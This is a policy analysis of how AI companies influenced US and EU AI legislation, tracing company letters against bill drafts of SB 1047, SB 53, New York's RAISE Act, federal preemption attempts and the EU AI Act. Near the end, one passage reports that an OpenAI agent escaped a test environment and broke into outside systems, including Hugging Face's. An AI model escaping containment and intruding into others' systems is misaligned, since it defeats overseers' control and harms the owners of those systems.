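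A narrower definition would give a much smaller number. The study is, by its own account, primarily descriptive, and doesn't try to measure the extent of capture or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Yet it urges policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, and in a public summary, Birhane and colleagues call the industry's control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. The threat may be that serious, but the study's counts can't establish that it is.

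Birhane and colleagues' figures on arguments are more useful, since recognising an argument takes less interpretation than recognising capture. They found arguments against regulation, or for less of it, in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common were, in order, that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), that it is red tape (15), that it harms the national interest, for example by making a country fall behind in an AI race, and that competitiveness should come first (12). The average number of mechanisms per article also rose, from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. They see this as a sign that framing is becoming more important, but there were only three periods, each around different events, so the rise could equally reflect what that summit was about.

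News coverage is also hard to use as a measure of corporate influence, because companies influence the coverage. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times's AI coverage in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. A story full of industry arguments may reflect what officials are hearing, or only whom the reporter interviewed.

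### Six Senate hearings

Hearings avoid this problem because the transcript records what witnesses told senators and how the senators replied. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

Leach's paper lists 21 witnesses. Eight testified for technology companies, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and three smaller firms that work on synthetic voices and video. Leach classes another three as researchers with industry ties, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two as people who had left the industry. The other eight were four academics, three representatives of the news and broadcasting business, and New Hampshire's secretary of state, who runs the state's elections. This list doesn't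 match Leach's description of the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, or the figure of ten out of sixteen given at one point in the paper.

Company witnesses were the largest group but not a majority, and the hearing on journalism had none from an AI company. Better evidence of imbalance is that no trade union, consumer organisation or civil rights group testified at any of the six hearings. Senators heard a good deal about what AI might do to the news business and elections, but nobody represented the call-centre workers or tenants it might also affect.

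Leach identified three ideas that witnesses and senators shared, one of which was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but said that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's caveat. Company witnesses weren't the only enthusiasts. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about the dangers of AI, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

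Another shared idea was that AI is inevitable. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had asked for one.

The third idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building AI that carries American values and that strict rules would help China. The head of one start-up warned senators against adopting China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons wanted the United States to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. IBM's representative asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology itself. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies were asking for the same thing.

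Leach argues that senators took these ideas from industry. The order of the remarks supports this in one case but not in others. Blumenthal's remark about cancer and climate change came after Altman's. But Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the phrase. Coons's remark also came at the first hearing, while the start-up executive spoke at the fifth. Senators and executives may have picked up the same ideas from newspapers, or from each other in private meetings.

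Leach sorts the testimony into themes and gives representative quotations, but doesn't report how often each theme appeared or whether a second person checked the sorting. Without counts, readers can't tell how often "frequently" is. Leach also treats industry's forecasts as misunderstandings, partly because they lacked evidence when witnesses made them. But a forecast that serves a witness's interests can still come true, so its accuracy has to be judged separately from who made it.

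The shared ideas also ruled out less than Leach suggests. When Blumenthal dismissed a pause, he compared the AI industry to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds like an argument for regulation. The belief that AI development is inevitable probably made a halt seem unrealistic in 2023. Congress has still considered bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, though none of them is law.

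Stronger evidence might connect an argument to an official document, as a study of online privacy that Leach draws on does. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found that technology executives had presented privacy as a matter of users' choice and control at more than 15 Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020. Waldman also found that reports and guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, often adopted industry practices as a way to meet its standards. Nobody has yet done the same for the AI hearings.

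### What commenters send to agencies

Public comments are better evidence for testing Wagner's theory of information capture. If companies were flooding agencies with technical material until poorer groups gave up, the comments should show signs of it.

Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They used only dockets about AI that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments they removed came from individuals, so the results are mainly about organisations.

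They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. About 80% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations. They then compared types of commenter using a regression that holds comment length constant and allows for differences between organisations and between dockets. A typical business comment had about four citations. The last column of the table multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

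| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites.

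These results count against information capture through comments alone. In Wagner's account, companies gain control by supplying evidence that others can't match. Here, universities and campaign groups still took part, and their comments contained more documented evidence per page than those from businesses. An official who read only the comments would have plenty of material for checking companies' claims. Tran and colleagues also point out that businesses' sparse citations are at odds with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

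The test has gaps, however. Information overload depends on total volume, and holding length constant removes much of that from the comparison. In this model, doubling a comment's length goes with about 2.4 times as many citations. A company that sent a very long comment could still give officials more to read than a university did. The researchers also left out every attachment after the first. This was reasonable because most were duplicates or supporting documents, but a large number of supporting documents can also overload an agency. A developer's own test results may be the most technical material in a docket and still contain no citations.

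"Industry" is also a less clear-cut category than the table suggests. Trade associations usually represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with firms giving their views and their associations citing the law. The dockets cover AI of all kinds, so many of the businesses probably don't build frontier models. Results for the average business may therefore not hold for OpenAI or Google.

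Businesses cited their own work no more than other commenters did. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis had cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations, of which 13 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the papers were preprints, which have not been through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. However, preprints are normal in AI research, and this comparison includes only 117 business citations.

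Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen an official's options, and businesses as advocates for a particular policy. The data can't support that distinction, because they did not record what each comment argued for. A campaign group might cite 20 sources that all support the same policy.

The comments also don't show what happened outside the docket. A company that filed a comment may also have met with the agency's staff, and the meetings may have mattered more. Many of the requests have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to check for a commenter's influence. Earlier research on other industries also found that an agency may cite a comment without changing anything.

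Who comments on AI policy depends partly on how a government runs its consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of consultations on AI in three countries, found that individuals made up 36% of respondents in Australia and firms about 24%. The mix was quite different in the other two countries, whose governments had designed and publicised their consultations differently. An agency worried about hearing only from industry could therefore address this when it plans the consultation.

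### Agreements and contradictions

The interviews, news stories and hearings all suggest that companies put a lot of effort into framing the debate. Many of the same arguments appear in all three, such as that regulation threatens innovation and that a country that regulates will fall behind. These studies aren't fully independent, because policy experts read the news and watch Senate hearings. Still, Wei and colleagues' interviewees said the argument about falling behind China was used in private conversations with policymakers, while Leach found a version of it in public testimony. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies make these arguments often, but it is still unknown whether officials would have thought differently without them.

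The sources disagree most sharply about whether capture has happened. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought it had not, while Birhane and colleagues found capture mechanisms in 89 of 100 news articles. The findings differ mostly because the two studies define capture differently. Wei and colleagues require a policy outcome that harms the public, whereas a news story can meet Birhane and colleagues' standard without any policy outcome. Timing may also matter, since the interviews ended in February 2024 and the news sample runs to March 2025. Wei and colleagues' definition seems better for judging whether policy has gone wrong, and Birhane and colleagues' list of mechanisms is better for noticing tactics early.

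Experts named advocacy in 13 of 17 interviews, but it appeared in about two of 75 Reuters stories. The findings on lobbying are compatible, because a news agency would miss private meetings and dinners that a congressional staffer would remember. The interviews therefore deserve more weight on lobbying.

The interviews and the comments give a surprisingly consistent picture of how companies handle information. Companies flooding officials with material came up in only one interview, and Tran and colleagues found little sign of it. Companies withholding what they know came up in nine, and a company that withholds evidence will send comments with little evidence in them. Comments could also lack evidence because a busy policy team didn't take the time to cite sources. If withholding is the problem, limiting the length of comments wouldn't help, but disclosure rules or government testing of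 models might.

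## How company pressure affected US AI bills

Interviews and hearings show what companies argue for, but seldom whether their arguments changed a law. Bills are easier to study because legislatures publish dated drafts and companies often put their requests in letters. Political scientists call connecting the letters to the drafts "process tracing".

The researcher compares the drafts, lists the changes and looks for a documented request that came before each one. The researcher then tests other explanations, which is harder. The bill's author may have already planned the change, or many other groups may have wanted it. Unusual requests are therefore the most useful evidence. If one company asks for a threshold of $10 million and the next draft has that figure, coincidence is less likely than if the company was one of many that wanted a clause deleted.

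The tables below rate the evidence that a company's request changed a bill. "Strong" means a specific request came first, the text changed to match it, and other explanations seem unlikely. "Moderate" means others wanted the same change or the bill's author was already leaning toward it. "Weak" means the evidence is mostly timing and motive.

### What Anthropic got from SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Under the June version, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A new Frontier Model Division would oversee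 these rules. Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The state Senate had passed the bill 32–1. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, offering support if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sets safety standards and can sue a company for missing them before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols. Under its proposal, the state would punish companies that lied about their protocols, and a company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

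Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the result, as described by Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and by Anthropic. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training.

| Provision | Text in June | Anthropic's request | Text after August 15 | Evidence that the request caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, inside the Government Operations Agency | Abolish the division and let the agency raise the coverage threshold | Division abolished; the agency keeps three of its duties | Strong |
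| Quality of the safety protocol | Not a listed factor in judging a developer's care | Make it a factor after a catastrophe | Added as a factor | Strong |
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Only for missing protocols, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a "developer" | 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations | $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Moderate |
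| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Delete | Deleted | Moderate |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Less precision before training | Recorded before release | Moderate |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Delete | Kept | None (request refused) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | None (request refused) |

The abolition of the planned regulatory division is the best evidence of company influence, because the June analysis shows what Wiener had planned beforehand. He had promised the committee to flesh out the structure and responsibilities of the board that would supervise the division. Two months later, the amendments removed the division but kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine. Companies were not the division's only critics. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly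 Vote After Major Amendments* (2024) reports that many doubted it would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. But Anthropic had asked for the abolition in writing three weeks before the amendments. When Wiener explained them, he said he thought they had met the main objections from Anthropic and other companies, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

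According to the June analysis, Wiener had already agreed with another committee to restructure enforcement, so the change to fines is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than it first appears. Anthropic may have shaped the details, but some change was coming anyway. The $10 million fine-tuning figure closely matches Anthropic's, but Calvin presents it as protection for open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify and who had been complaining about the bill for months. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to describe the amendments as sensible responses to many people rather than a concession to one company.

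Wiener made three of the six main changes suggested in Anthropic's letter more or less in full, made one in part and mostly refused two. Anthropic (2024) gave a similar assessment in a letter to the governor on August 21, calling the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

Some amendments went against what Anthropic wanted. The state agency gained the power to issue binding rules for auditors, where the division could have issued only guidance, and Anthropic complained that this might bring back some pre-harm enforcement. The August changes are therefore poor evidence of capture, though they are good evidence of influence. Proving capture would require showing that the June text was better for the public. The committee thought the bill's duties were the least Californians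 should expect, while Anthropic thought the science was too young for a regulator to know which standards would work, and both views were reasonable in 2024.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

OpenAI (2024) instead wrote to Wiener on August 21, after the amendments, opposing the bill without asking for a change to any clause. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security and competition with China. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to urge a veto.

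Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and said smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. His reason differed from OpenAI's. He disagreed with people who say California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

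Newsom's message is closer to the objections of Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom's message uses the same eight words in a passage about federal guidance. Lofgren had also led a group of eight California Democrats that wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. The shared phrase suggests that someone in the governor's office had read her arguments, but it doesn't show that her arguments decided the outcome.

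The public record doesn't settle whether Lofgren's arguments came from companies or influenced theirs. She cited academic work and a federal report on open models, and most of her points were about immature science and the effect on open-source software. She also warned that companies might leave California, which is an argument companies make. OpenAI and the Chamber both cited her letter in their own, and a politician's objection can be more useful to a company than one it makes itself.

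Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it regulated models by size, also fits badly with his decision to sign SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 has the same technical threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bills differed much more in the duties they imposed, so those duties probably mattered more to him than he suggested in his veto message.

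### SB 53 keeps the disclosure and drops the liability

SB 53, also by Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and publish information about each new frontier model. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

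SB 53 omits much of SB 1047, including the general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, the required shutdown capability, the identity checks on cloud customers and the special board. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September. Technology companies had long objected to mandatory audits as burdensome.

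SB 53 partly resembles what Anthropic proposed in its 2024 letter. Companies decide what goes into their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them for misrepresenting what they do. The normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, which Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully a year earlier. But the law is weaker on liability than Anthropic's proposal, which would have made companies share liability when a bad protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

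Newsom's working group better explains SB 53's general design. After the veto, he asked academics and policy experts to recommend an approach, and in June 2025 they proposed transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines the following month. He also knew that Newsom had rejected a stronger bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only on September 8, a few days before the legislature passed it. The endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it came too late to explain the bill's contents.

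The other companies were less supportive of SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to work with the federal government's AI testing centre. The enacted law is at best a partial match, since it lets the state accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting. Meta set up a California super PAC the same month, but called the law a positive step after the signing. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, argued that states were regulating a national market and that this might violate the Constitution. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so any influence the investors had over SB 53 must have come earlier, through the provisions Wiener left out because he no longer thought he could pass them.

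### The OpenAI subpoenas

While the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticised the company. It issued them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company.

One recipient was Encode, a very small group that had sponsored SB 1047 and was working on SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had written the overview of the SB 1047 amendments in his previous job. Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena also asked for documents about SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate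 its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, described a similarly broad demand and said he had no connection with Musk either.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that subpoenas are an ordinary part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and several other groups had campaigned against the restructuring at about the same time. Kwon said that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it should fit with other standards. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

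The question about funding was fair in some cases. The Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed, had received a large donation from Musk years earlier, and Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit. The demand for documents about SB 53 is much harder to defend, since a state transparency bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for Encode's conversations with legislators.

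If the subpoena was meant to stop SB 53, it failed. Encode kept campaigning and the bill became law. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a group with a handful of staff can't easily spare, and other small groups could see what had happened to Encode. Process tracing can't detect whether any of them stayed out of the next campaign as a result, because it relies on changes in a bill's text.

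### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to have safety protocols and banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

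Objections quickly followed from a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who publicly attacked the bill, and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who complained that it might allow multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical breaches, which could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December, when news outlets reported that she had proposed replacing most of its text with California's. By then Leading the Future had announced that it would spend heavily against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly.

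Hochul signed the act that month after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, cut the fines by 90%, and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The act still differed from California's law in keeping a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adding an oversight office within New York's financial regulator.

A start-up that raises $2 billion and spends most of it on training, but sells nothing yet, would have been covered in June but is exempt from the main duties under the new threshold. The change weakens the argument that the law creates a barrier to entry, but it also leaves out a company that could build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

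New York governors often use the threat of a veto to rewrite bills, including bills unrelated to AI, so Hochul's demand for changes is weak evidence of lobbying. Matching California was also a sensible aim in itself. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging across American and foreign rules that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. Still, companies had been asking for lower fines and more consistency between states, and they got both. The industry's opposition probably strengthened Hochul's bargaining position or her resolve, but the record doesn't point to any one company.

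### Federal preemption

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal approach that would override state AI laws. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea but hadn't invented it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024, and many Republicans had their own reasons to dislike regulation by California.

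In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it because they did not want to lose state powers. Child safety groups and musicians also opposed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so the frontier companies were divided. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

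That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Once the deal collapsed, the result was obvious, and even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. A day or two earlier, the vote might have been close. But the moratorium failed despite support from some of the best-funded lobbyists in Washington. Its failure fits the earlier finding that defending existing policy is easier than changing it.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill without preemption, but with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. He used it to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, tell the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered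 too burdensome, and threaten to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a draft law that would preempt state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

The order gave the industry's supporters part of what Congress had twice refused. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, already agreed with them. Companies don't need to write to an official who already shares their views, so this kind of influence, if it was influence, is almost impossible to trace through documents.

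Congress returned to preemption in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its three-year preemption clause targeted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. The clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The safeguards campaigner Brendan Steinhauser said in a statement on the news site ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*,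 Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

On July 23, the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after publishing the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ripon Advance reported that this version still aimed for uniform national standards. The revised bill that Trahan published in December no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

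| Provision | Earlier text | Request or pressure | Later text | Evidence that company pressure caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | 72 hours in SB 1047 | Anthropic asked for 15 days in 2024 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Moderate |
| SB 53, independent audits | Annual from 2030, in the July 2025 draft | General industry opposition to audits | Removed | Weak |
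| RAISE Act, main threshold | $100 million spent on computing | Clark's concern about smaller companies | $500 million in revenue | Moderate |
| RAISE Act, maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | Clark's complaint about large fines for minor breaches | $1 million, then $3 million | Moderate |
| RAISE Act, release of dangerous models | Banned | Investors opposed the whole bill | Ban removed | Weak |
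| 2025 federal moratorium | Ten-year halt to state enforcement | OpenAI and others wanted preemption | Struck out | None (request failed) |
| 2026 federal preemption | Three years | Sponsors and some companies wanted uniform rules | Absent from the revised bill | None (change went the other way) |

### Governors, gridlock, China and open source

Governors' own opinions explain a good deal of what happened in the states. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument in 2024 and signed a law that several companies disliked in 2025, which suggests he wasn't simply doing what the industry told him. But he also noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor whose state depends on an industry may protect it without being asked. That would still be a form of industry influence, but there would be no company request to compare with the governor's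 decision.

Legislative gridlock explains much of what has happened to AI bills in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Anthropic had already told Newsom in 2024 that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. Gridlock blocks preemption as readily as it blocks safety rules, so it also hurts companies that want to override state laws. It can't explain the changes to the state bills, because those bills all passed.

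The argument that regulation would hold the US back against China appears throughout company letters but is almost absent from the state decisions. Newsom's veto message does not mention China. Lofgren worried about American competitiveness, but her example was Meta withholding a model from Europe. The argument has carried more weight in Washington, where Trump's executive order presented state regulation as a handicap in a race with America's adversaries. Companies had been telling officials the same thing for years, so the argument may be how their lobbying worked rather than a separate explanation.

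Technical objections are the most serious alternative to company pressure as an explanation for what happened to SB 1047. In June 2024, before Anthropic's letter, the Assembly committee narrowed the shutdown rule so that developers would not be responsible for copies of their models outside their control. Open-source developers and the California Chamber of Commerce had been asking for that change. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support open models, told Wiener that the definitions were still vague and the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng also opposed the bill. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open source.

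Some of these objections were tied to commercial interests. Meta released its models openly and opposed the bill, and Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. But many open-source developers had no such ties, and the complaint that nobody could list every safety test before a months-long training run was a good one. After the August amendments, a second letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said that the bill had improved but still had substantial problems. Wiener would probably have weakened SB 1047 even if Anthropic had never written. Without Anthropic's input, he would have been least likely to add the factor about the quality of a company's protocol, and perhaps to abolish the division.

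### The bills in December 2026

By early December 2026 the three main federal proposals were all stricter than anything the companies had accepted in California. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, as the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations. FRONTIER is the mildest of the three because it would set no binding federal safety standards.

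None of these bills would override stronger state laws. One possible reason is that Republicans had required preemption in exchange for their support, and Trahan dropped it when she published a bill without Obernolte. But the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and doesn't preempt stronger state laws either. The midterms may be another reason, since Democrats will control Congress from January. Events also changed the debate. Bullock says a remarkable shift in AI policy, most visible inside the Trump administration, began in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that month and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. After that incident, it was harder to argue that states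 should stop regulating while Congress decided what to do.

The current Congress has until early January to pass the bills, after which they would have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The White House has moved faster than Congress on external audits. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, though Wiener had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 fifteen months earlier. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on December 7, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could add a federal standard.

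## How company pressure affected European AI rules

The European Union already has a law on frontier models, so researchers can trace what companies asked for from the first draft into enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each wrote its own version. The three institutions then negotiated a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2025.

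Many of the relevant documents come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that wants to limit corporate lobbyists' access to EU institutions. It obtained several through freedom-of-information requests. The documents are very useful, but they don't always fully support the group's conclusions.

### OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal put its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. A model like GPT-3 has no single use, and in 2022 EU legislators began to discuss treating such models as high-risk too. Their developers would then have had to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

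Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials about the proposed AI rules in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, published the white paper and described the Commission's records of the meetings. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, and permission to make urgent safety updates without a new assessment.

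Parliament's June 2023 version contained neither the amendment nor a general high-risk label for these models. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Parliament's version was only a negotiating position, although Perrigo calls it the final text.

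The evidence that OpenAI caused the change is weak. Google and Microsoft were asking for much the same thing, and in March 2023, six months after the white paper, Parliament's two lead negotiators still proposed to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Whatever changed their minds probably happened that spring. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI in March alone. Two-thirds of the 277 meetings they registered by mid-October were with companies or trade associations, and only about one in ten was with civil society. This is moderate evidence that the industry as a whole had influence. But Axel Voss, a centre-right member, had also reasonably objected that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk.

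Parliament still regulated the models by creating a separate category, "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks and disclose their use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category.

### What companies asked for in the final negotiations

In autumn 2023 Google, Microsoft and Meta sent national governments detailed edits to the draft AI Act. Meta's document ran to 134 pages and copied the layout the negotiators were using, with an extra column for "Meta's suggestion". Few campaign groups have the staff to produce such a document. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained company papers from the Swedish government and quotes from them. The table compares some of the requests with the final Act.

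| Subject | Request | Final Act | Did companies get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for the most capable models | Google wanted this tier rejected; Microsoft wanted rules only for this tier | Extra duties for the top tier, lighter ones for other models | Partly |
| Independent experts | Microsoft wanted references to them removed | Developers must test top-tier models but may do it themselves | Yes |
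| Disclosure of copyrighted training data | All three wanted it removed | Developers must publish a summary of their training content | No |
| Environmental impact | Microsoft wanted to report on energy efficiency instead | Developers must document energy use | Mostly |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Microsoft wanted this only for images, audio and video | Applies to text chatbots too | No |

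Companies may not have been solely responsible even for the change on independent experts. The US government had separately suggested in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

*Byte by byte* concludes that large technology companies had largely succeeded in preventing necessary requirements for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory published it in November 2023, before negotiators reached a deal, and the final law doesn't support that conclusion. The group has stronger evidence about access to officials. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society.

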